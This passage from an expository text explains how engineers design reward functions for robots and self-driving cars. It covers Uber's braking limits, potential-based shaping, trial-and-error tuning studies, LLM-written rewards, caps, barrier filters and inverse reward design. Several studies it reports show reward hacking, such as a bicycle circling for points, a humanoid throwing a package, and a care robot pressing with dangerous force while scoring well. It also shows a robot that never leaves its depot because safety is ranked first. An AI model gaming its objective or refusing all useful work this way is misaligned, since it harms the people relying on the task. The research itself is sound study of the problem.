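When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's commands took priority. The software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided Herzberg.

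Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. However, the cars drove no faster than 40 kilometres per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about faster or busier roads.

False braking has also proved dangerous in later robotaxis. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Zoox after two of its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), a vehicle might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. With a motorcyclist approaching from behind, unnecessary braking could cause the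 collision it was meant to prevent.

Zoox fixed the problem with a software update, and NHTSA closed its investigation based on the company's data. In 2024, Cruise had also recalled its 1,194 robotaxis for unexpected braking. Cruise's update improved perception, prediction and planning, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. Better perception and prediction can reduce false stops without making the car miss more pedestrians. Reducing how hard the car can brake makes false stops milder, but it also makes real emergencies more dangerous.

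Designers of ordinary cars face the same choice. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new US cars and light trucks now have automatic emergency braking. To meet the automakers' voluntary commitment, a system only had to slow the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, or by 5 in both. Even this modest standard gives credit for reducing the speed of a crash, whereas Uber's software in 2018 did not brake hard to do this.

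The federal rule is stricter and covers both failing to brake and braking needlessly. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as it stood in August 2026, a car must stop or slow in time to avoid a pedestrian dummy in a series of track tests. In false-alarm tests, it must not add 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to the braking the driver would produce. The performance requirements set no limit on jerk in a real emergency.

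The standard generally forbids manufacturers from providing a switch that disables emergency braking, but it allows deactivation when another vehicle system would interfere with the braking. Uber turned off Volvo's system for a similar reason. The false-alarm tests use a steel plate like those that cover holes in roads. A car that doesn't brake for such a plate might still brake for a cyclist in a nearby crosswalk, as Zoox's vehicles did.

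Most manufacturers were due to comply by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 and asked for data on false braking and its dangers, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In earlier preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. A delay would give engineers more time to reduce false stops, but it would also let manufacturers keep selling cars that fail the rule's pedestrian tests for longer.

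## Why do experienced engineers write reward functions that miss the task?

Engineers often use reward shaping, as in the Lego experiment, adding bonuses to help a robot learn faster. Each bonus can seem sensible, but together they may make the wrong behaviour score best.

### Circling for points

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it gained points on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

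*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a smaller example. A robot moves along a short track, losing 1 point for every move except the last, into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 points for each of the three forward moves before the last. Each of those moves now earns 2 points, while moving back still loses 1, so a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point. The direct route earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points and ends the run. A robot that steps forward and back 107 times earns 107 points and can continue indefinitely.

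Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The engineer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the bonus is

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. On Klassen's track, which has no discounting, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 points for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back. Stepping forward and back then costs 2 points, as it did before the engineer added anything.

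Adding up the bonuses over a run shows why the best policy stays the same. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over a run of any length, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out, so the total bonus depends only on the first and last states. The robot's actions don't affect the first state. In a long run, discounting shrinks the last state's term towards zero, and engineers can remove it from a short run by setting the potential to zero in every state that ends the run. The bonuses then change every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

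The guarantee applies to whole runs, so the bonus at a single step can seem to reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot stands 10 metres from a door, its potential is minus its distance from the door in metres, and γ is 0.99. If it stands still, it earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these bonuses is 10 points. A robot that drives to the door also collects 10 points in discounted bonuses, so the original reward for arriving determines which robot scores higher.

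Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy score best, unless the engineer knows more about the task. Such a bonus may still be harmless on a particular robot, but the engineer has to check.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, which depends on the choice of potential. According to Klassen, learning would be easiest if the potential equalled the highest return the robot could still earn from each state. Engineers don't know that return in advance, so they estimate it. In a grid where each move costs 1 point and succeeds about 80% of the time, a reasonable estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Rewards added this way also preserve any faults in the original reward function, because they don't change how it ranks policies.

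### Shaping and tuning in practice

Engineers rarely use this protection. In a 2021 survey of 19 papers on self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 used reward shaping. They examined eight of those 13 closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or gave a guarantee like that of Ng and colleagues.

The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. This is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team reported that its car in a racing video game missed the best path partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

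A fuel term can also discourage useful behaviour, such as accelerating to avoid a collision. But Knox and colleagues point out that fuel is a real cost. With the right weight, saving fuel would almost never outweigh avoiding a crash. A reward for staying in the centre of the lane has no right weight, because staying there has no value of its own. Penalties on torque and jerk probably fall in between, because they partly measure real wear and partly steer the robot towards a gait that engineers like.

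All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their reward functions by trial and error. There are too many possible combinations of weights to search thoroughly. Trying just three values for each weight in Bohlinger and Peters's 23-term formula would take about 94 billion training runs, while nine terms would take 19,683. Seo and colleagues say they kept their humanoid rewards below ten terms partly to make tuning easier.

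An engineer who tunes a reward function by keeping whatever works best may also end up with numbers that suit a particular learning algorithm, discount factor and length of training instead of the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that engineers then train the final policy for longer than the policies they used for tuning, so they use the reward function in conditions where they never tested it.

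### The Hungry Thirsty grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how serious this problem is. They first asked 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% had designed it by trial and error. Their experiments used a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, which is small enough for a computer to work out the best policy.

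The simulated world is a grid of 16 or 36 squares with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, an agent can move one square, eat or drink. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It is hungry again after any step in which it doesn't eat. The task is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

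A reward function for this world has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest one gives 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, which matches the task exactly.

Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with each of 5,196 reward functions, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents avoided hunger during training, then changed one learning setting and ranked them again. They also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions written by people. In the table, 1 would mean that two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated.

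| What changed | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate (how far each experience shifts the estimates), 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, six pairs | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A good result with one setting was almost no help in predicting the result with another. One reward function gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents avoided hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps. With 0.99, they avoided it for only about 13,000.

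Chance explains some of the differences. The largest gap between two algorithms using the same reward function was 232,055 steps without hunger against 107. When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison with 30 runs each, the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people who knew reinforcement learning. The paper calls them experts, but 17 were doctoral students, 12 were other students, and one was a postdoctoral researcher. The results may not hold for engineers with years of experience on real robots, though a walking robot's reward function is much harder to write than four numbers for a grid.

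Participants had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. They received $40, plus another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The reward function had to work wherever the food and water were. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the simplest reward function, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward function and measured how long it kept the agent from being hungry. 83% of the reward functions led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had written a reward function that did not encode the task. Poor training can't explain these failures, because the calculation didn't depend on training. It did use each participant's own discount factor, so a badly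 chosen one could have caused some of the failures.

Participants also fitted their reward functions to their own algorithms. Twenty-two had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward function that clearly outperformed their final choice when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded version reached about 138,000 steps without hunger, while the final version reached about 1,000.

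The 68% figure is less certain than the 53% figure. Booth and colleagues counted any lead of 20,000 steps over 5,000 training episodes, and some leads of that size could have arisen by chance because there were three algorithms and several discarded versions per person.

### Good moments and good runs

Most participants made the mistake of scoring each state by how good it looked, even though the algorithm adds up the scores over the whole run. In the transcripts, 83% of participants reasoned about single states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

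One participant decided that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The scores followed that order:

| State | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

These scores rank moments reasonably, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever without eating.

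Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance in the smaller grid, and that an agent which keeps drinking never gets thirsty. At the water it earns 0.3 points per step. If it sets out for the food and doesn't get thirsty on the way, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points. It then eats for an average of ten steps, nine worth 1 point and the last, when it becomes thirsty, worth −0.35. The walk back, hungry and thirsty, costs 9 points, and the first drink earns 0.3:

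2.7 + 8.65 − 9 + 0.3 = 2.65

A successful trip takes 29 steps, in which time an agent at the water would have earned 8.7 points. The agent reaches the food without getting thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Otherwise it has to turn back hungry. The last column of the table includes these failed trips.

| Distance | Points for a successful trip | Points for staying at the water as long | Average points per step for an agent that keeps trying to eat |
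|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 6.85 | 5.1 | 0.32 |
| 9 steps | 2.65 | 8.7 | −0.08 |

When the food and water are three steps apart, trying to eat scores slightly better than staying at the water, which earns 0.3 per step. When they are nine steps apart, trying to eat scores much worse. A participant who tested this reward only with food and water close together might have seen the agent eat and concluded that the reward values were right.

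The simplest reward function gives 10 points for the successful trip and none for staying at the water, at either distance. An engineer who still wants to encourage drinking could use the method of Ng and colleagues and assign a potential of 0.3 to states in which the agent isn't thirsty. Without discounting, the agent would gain 0.3 points when it quenches its thirst, earn nothing more for staying at the water, and lose the 0.3 points when it gets thirsty again.

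People can know about a flaw and still write it into a reward function. Another participant explained that a positive score for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet gave 0.5 points for this state. The reward function failed when food and water were in opposite corners. The driving system Roach had a similar fault, as it earned points while standing still.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions. One defines the task and stays fixed, so that engineers can use it to judge the result. They can tune the other to help a particular algorithm learn.

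### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write and revise reward functions much faster than a person. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a program that automates the whole cycle:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy with each one that runs.
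3. A fitness score, which people supply, rates how well each policy does the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a record of how each term and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, with five rounds per search. That allows up to 400 reward functions per task, while Booth and colleagues' participants tried about four each.

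In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand scored higher by keeping away. A revision replaced this with a term that is highest when a fingertip is close to the object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. A record of each reward term helps with such repairs. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, without this record, average results on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

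Eureka's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The human rewards had the advantage of learning settings tuned for them. But Eureka could select its reward functions using the same score that decided the comparison, and the human rewards were not tuned again.

The cycle removes the error in the Hungry Thirsty example, as long as the fitness score is right. If the score counts steps without hunger, an agent that only drinks scores zero, and the program drops the reward function that trained it, even if the four numbers look sensible. The cycle doesn't remove the tendency to fit a reward function to one algorithm, and may make it worse, because the program chooses from hundreds of candidates using the same algorithm and settings.

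A good score in simulation also doesn't guarantee that a real robot will move. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka, on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The real robot did not walk at all when its policy was trained with a reward from the original Eureka and without variations in the simulated physics. DrEureka's prompt included a safety instruction, because a policy can raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors. The reward DrEureka produced led to a speed of 1.21 metres per second, still without varied physics. When the language model also chose how much to vary friction and other properties, the best policy reached 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed version.

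People still had to think of the safety instruction and help the program choose realistic physics. Without limits that DrEureka derived by testing an initial policy, 15 of 16 choices of physics led to jerky or unsafe movement on the real robot.

Language models are not reliably better at choosing numbers either. In a 2025 test on a simulated humanoid, reported by Li and colleagues, a reward function that a language model wrote in one attempt left an average speed error of 1.13 metres per second, compared with 0.41 for a human-designed reward. Dividing the task into steps, with a separate reward for each, reduced the language model's error to 0.46. *MAPL* (2026), a study of robot locomotion, concludes that such methods still need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning on complex tasks.

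Some researchers now give the language model a smaller part of the job. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose formal rules for a gait, such as when a foot should touch the ground. The method then uses recordings of expert movement to set the numbers in those rules and remove rules that the experts regularly break. The study tested this only in simulation. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a software agent working on a four-legged robot adapted and tuned reward terms from published code instead of writing its own. Human engineers seem to do something similar when they copy weights, and the agent's approach could carry over the same mistakes.

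### When the fitness score misses something

A fitness score can leave out part of the task just as a reward function can. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward function, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The fitness score didn't reflect this because it only checked whether the package arrived.

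Lee and colleagues therefore added a model that watches videos of the robot and describes what went wrong. In an early round, the humanoid delivered the package every time by leaning on it with its torso. The model noticed that the hands had little contact, and the program changed the reward so that pushing earned points only while both hands touched the package. Another language model, which judged the videos on a scale from 0 to 1, rated how well the robot followed the instruction:

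| Source of the reward function | Package task | Average of four humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The human-written rewards did worst, so automating the work did not introduce the problem. But language models gave both the feedback and the final ratings, and if the two models miss the same things, the ratings are too high.

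In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) compared six published methods with the same amount of training, had people check the results, and found that most performed similarly. Of 30 design choices they tested, only four clearly helped, including a summary of the feedback and a memory of the last four exchanges. Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the language models mostly adjusted weights in a sum, much as human engineers do.

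Two of the researchers then rated videos of the trained robots. On simulated humanoid tasks involving walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The fault was in the benchmark's human-written reward. The researchers hand-wrote simple policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well.

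In a simulated care task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. Neither people nor models can reliably detect such a force from video. Human ratings of success had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark score for the care tasks, compared with 0.78 for simpler tasks with a robot arm. The language model that judged videos also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, until the researchers noticed and re-rendered them.

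## Can fixed limits or learned rewards replace weights set by hand?

Engineers can set a limit on a quantity instead of giving it a weight, or they can have a program infer the reward from people's behaviour, their choices or video. Both approaches reduce tuning by hand, but engineers still have to choose the limits, the examples and what the robot measures.

### A cap instead of a weight

In constrained learning, engineers take a quantity such as energy use, torque or collisions out of the reward and give it a cap:

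maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ cap

The cost here is the quantity itself, measured separately over a run. The most common algorithm turns the cap back into a penalty, but adjusts the weight of that penalty during training. This adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

score = return − λ × (cost − cap)

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (cost − cap))

If the robot exceeds the cap, λ rises and the penalty gets heavier. If the robot stays below it, λ falls, at the lowest to zero. Suppose a robot uses 100 joules per run when energy is free, and 4 joules less for every 0.01 added to λ. With a cap of 60 joules and a step size of 0.001, training would go like this:

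| Round | λ | Energy used | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 J | +0.040 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 84 J | +0.024 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 74 J | +0.014 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 60.4 J | +0.0004 |

A fixed weight of 0.1 would give the same balance, but engineers would not know that number before training. They can set the 60-joule limit in advance because they can derive it from the size of the battery.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used this method on BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall. They capped the energy of its motors at 60 joules per 24-second run, an average of 2.5 watts, and also capped a measure of how differently its left and right sides moved. On the real robot, they compared the result with a model predictive controller and with ordinary reinforcement learning that used a weighted energy penalty:

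| Method | Speed | Motor power | Energy per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W | 74 J |
| Weighted penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W | 31 J |
| Cap | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W | 14 J |

The figures are averages over ten 10-second runs that the researchers selected for their similar speeds. The robot with the cap also bent its knees less and put its feet down more lightly, although the reward had no term for straighter knees.

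For the weighted penalty, they tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. In simulation, low weights saved little energy and high ones made the robot fall. All nine stayed fixed throughout training, while λ started at zero, so the robot could learn to walk first. Bohlinger and Peters get a similar effect by phasing in their penalties, so a weighted penalty that grew during training might have closed part of the gap.

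The cap replaced one weight, but the reward function still had twelve other terms with weights set by hand. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also had to search for the cap, by training policies at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and choosing the lowest at which the robot still learned to walk reliably. Faster walking, at 0.2 metres per second, needed a higher cap of 80 joules, and they expect climbing stairs to need a higher one too.

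They also tried to cap self-collisions, foot speed at contact and foot clearance. With five caps at once, the simulated robot fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tested met the cap on self-collisions. Similar sets of caps have worked on four-legged robots, but a humanoid balances on a much smaller area, which probably leaves fewer movements that satisfy every limit.

For a self-driving car, a cap would let engineers write down the crash rate they accept, such as one per 829,000 kilometres, without calculating the collision penalty that corresponds to it. But λ can only respond to crashes that happen in training. At that rate, even the 1.6 billion kilometres in Apple's experiment would contain only about 1,900 crashes, so each update to λ would be based on very few. A cap on an average also permits bad single runs. For example, a robot that uses 50 joules in each of nine runs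 and 150 in the tenth meets an average cap of 60 joules.

### A barrier around the unsafe region

Control barrier functions set a limit that applies at every moment. An engineer defines a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

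The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. For a robot approaching a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. It shrinks at the speed of approach, so the condition becomes

speed towards the wall ≤ α × (distance − margin)

With a margin of 0.5 metres and α set to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, at up to 0.3 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, and not at all from 0.5 metres away.

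A program called a safety filter checks every command against this condition and makes the smallest change that satisfies it. Suppose the robot is 0.8 metres from the wall and the command is to move at 0.8 metres per second towards it and 0.6 along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.3 and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot keeps moving along the wall. A larger reward for speed wouldn't change this, because the filter doesn't add up rewards.

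This guarantee assumes the robot can change its speed as fast as the filter requires. When the robot is moving at the highest speed the filter allows, it must decelerate at α times its current speed. Lee's cart, which travels at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, therefore needs an α of at most 2. With an α of 2, it begins to slow half a metre before the margin, which is twice its shortest stopping distance. If α is 5, the filter allows full speed until 0.2 metres before the margin, and the cart overshoots by 5 centimetres. A lower α is safer but makes the robot slow down earlier, so engineers still trade speed against safety when they choose α.

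### Barriers on the Unitree G1

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter only during training. The filter corrects the policy's unsafe commands, and the reward function penalises the policy for proposing them. The aim is a policy that no longer needs correcting, which would reduce computation on the robot and reliance on exact position estimates.

They compared the parts of this method in a simulated task where a disc had to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the disc succeeded.

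| Training | With the filter after training | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse after the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one, probably because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Training with both the filter and the penalty made hardly any difference compared with the penalty alone in this test, but the gap grew to about four percentage points (91.7% against 87.6%) when the motion was randomly disturbed. Even the policy trained with both failed in about 7% of layouts without the filter, so it no longer had the guarantee that makes barriers attractive.

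The penalty also reintroduces a weight, which was 100 in this task, while reaching the goal earned 1 point and hitting an obstacle lost 1. If the proposed action would move the disc toward a wall at 0.8 metres per second when the limit was 0.3, the disc would lose about 113 points in a single step.

For the Unitree G1 humanoid, Yang and colleagues used one barrier for obstacles and another for stairs. The stair barrier measures how far the swinging foot is from the front of the next step, which addresses the problem Cassie had with its toe. Without a filter, the real robot changed its speed to avoid obstacles even when the command would have driven it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high. Under a policy trained without the barrier, the robot caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. These were demonstrations, with no count of attempts or failures.

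Engineers had to define *h* separately for each hazard. The G1's obstacle barrier treats every obstacle as an upright cylinder whose position comes from a depth camera. If the camera misses a low cable, or the cylinder is narrower than the real object, the robot can satisfy the condition and still hit something.

Filters that stay on the robot have similar limits. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a person steered a real humanoid's hand towards an obstacle. The filter prevented every collision in one set of trials. In three other trials, which apparently used a different value for one tuning constant, the modelled shapes of the hand and the obstacle overlapped every time, by up to 8 centimetres.

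A robot also has to touch some objects to do its job. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that builds its constraints from a camera on the robot, but leaves out the object the operator has selected. Otherwise, the filter could keep the robot's hand away from the switch it needs to operate. But this exception also means the filter would not stop the hand from hitting the switch too hard unless engineers added a separate limit on force.

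### Safety first, and then nothing happens

Engineers can also rank their objectives. The robot compares its options on the most important objective and considers the next one only to break a tie. Engineers don't have to decide how many jolts are as bad as one collision, because the robot will accept any number of jolts to avoid a collision.

Suppose a delivery robot puts safety first, comfort second and delivery third:

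| Option | Chance of a collision | Highest jerk | Parcel delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | no |
| Slow route | 1 in a million | 2 m/s³ | yes |
| Fast route | 2 in a million | 6 m/s³ | yes |

Every real trip carries some risk of a crash, so staying at the depot always scores best on the first objective. The other two objectives never affect the choice, and the robot would never leave. In the terms of Knox and colleagues, it has no indifference point, because no crash rate above zero is low enough to make a trip as good as staying.

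Engineers could add a tolerance. If they treat every risk below one in 100,000 as equally safe, all three options tie on safety. The robot then compares comfort and again chooses the depot, because a parked robot doesn't jolt. It will set off only if engineers rank delivery above comfort. Delivery then needs its own tolerance, or the robot will accept any amount of jerk to arrive a second earlier. Each tolerance is a number that an engineer has to justify, much like a cap.

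Strict ranking works better when many actions satisfy the top objective equally well. A legged robot can keep its balance with many arm movements, so lower-ranked objectives can determine which one it uses. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) combines learning with ranked optimisation. Engineers can set different constraints for training and for use, and adjust parameters on the finished robot within those constraints. This avoids the retraining an ordinary policy needs whenever its reward changes.

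The ranking also has to be right. In Tempe, Uber's limits on braking and jerk in effect ranked above reducing the severity of a crash, and the car stayed within them when it should not have.

### The humanoid that kneels

In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also stand still or move out of the way, depending on what kind of human presence it detects. What the company calls a safe motion system works as a set of fixed rules that take priority over the robot's task, although AI software helps to detect people.

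Kneeling makes sense for a walking robot because cutting its power would make it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. An industrial arm, by contrast, usually becomes safe when someone cuts its power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this difference the "fail-passive gap". They connected a humanoid to a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller, and could assess that external chain with established methods. They could not certify the robot's own reaction, because the robot needs working motors and software to reach a safe position.

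Agility faced this problem in earlier models. Digit's emergency stop kept the motors powered until the robot could halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop for this kind of safety, and the company later added an external safety system, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. A kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall if something else goes wrong.

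The rule replaces the walls that earlier Digits had to work behind. An Agility executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) said that nobody could put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needed a 10-by-20 enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

In exchange, the robot loses working time. Suppose each interruption lasts 30 seconds, including getting up again. If four people an hour come close, the robot loses 3% of its time. If forty do, it loses a third, and each unit of work takes 50% longer. The loss matters less where the robot has time to spare. At a factory of the parts maker Schaeffler, one Digit can load an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean the parts, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, so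 short pauses there may not reduce output.

If the robot's time is worth 30 dollars an hour, a 30-second interruption to kneel costs 25 cents. If an injury costs 500,000 dollars, kneeling saves money whenever it prevents more than one injury in two million encounters. A weighted reward with accurate prices would probably lead to much the same behaviour, but a rule is easier to inspect and test, because engineers would have to train the robot on the reward and then check that it had learned to kneel.

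Customers can see how much work is lost to kneeling every day, but not how many injuries it prevents. According to eWeek, Agility's case to its customers rests on output and cost. A customer whose robot spends a third of its shift kneeling therefore has a reason to ask for a smaller detection distance. Like a reward weight, that distance trades work against safety. The rule also doesn't cover anything its designers left out, so a robot can follow it correctly while kneeling in front of a fire exit.

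Agility planned to deliver the first units in December 2026 and to expand after collecting operational and safety data. Those data could show how often the robot kneels and which people it kneels for.

### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a different approach, which keeps the reward function as the engineer wrote it but makes the robot less certain of it in unfamiliar places. They reason that engineers write a reward for particular surroundings and check that it works there, so the reward is good evidence of what the engineers want in those surroundings but weak evidence elsewhere.

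The robot considers many possible intended rewards. For each, it asks how likely the engineer would have been to write the actual formula:

probability of the written reward, given an intended reward ∝ exp(β × intended return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the surroundings the engineer had in mind)

A high β means the robot strongly assumes that the engineer's formula works well there. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each candidate reward is the intended one. When the robot meets something new, it chooses an action that does reasonably well under every reward that is still plausible.

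Suppose an engineer designs a delivery robot in summer and rewards it with one point per metre of progress. In winter, the robot can take a shortcut that gains 600 metres but crosses 20 metres of ice, or a clear detour that gains 450 metres. The written reward has no term for ice. The robot considers two possibilities, that the engineer doesn't mind ice or that each metre of ice should subtract 50 points.

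| Intended reward | Short cut over ice | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Ice is harmless | 600 | 450 |
| Ice costs 50 points per metre | −400 | 450 |

The engineer was thinking of streets without ice, so both possibilities fit the written reward equally well. If the robot assigns them equal probability, the short cut is worth 100 points on average and the detour 450. The robot therefore takes the detour, although the written reward alone favours the short cut.

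If the engineer had designed the robot for this icy street and still left ice out of the formula, that would suggest ice was harmless, because an engineer who wanted the robot to avoid ice would be very unlikely to have written a formula that sends it across. With β at 0.01 and only these two formulas to choose between, the robot would assign a probability above 99.9% to ice being harmless.

The 2017 experiments used simulated grid worlds, not a physical robot. In the main example, the designer forgets that the robot might meet lava. The robot drives through the lava if it takes the written reward literally, but goes around if it treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

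The engineer still has to supply the set of possible rewards, their initial probabilities, β and the degree of caution. The robot also needs to distinguish ice from asphalt. If its sensors give the same reading for both, it will cross the ice with no extra caution, but if they pick up every difference, it may also avoid wet leaves and fresh paint. A very cautious robot in a changing city could then end up like the one that never leaves the depot.

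### Rewards learned from people

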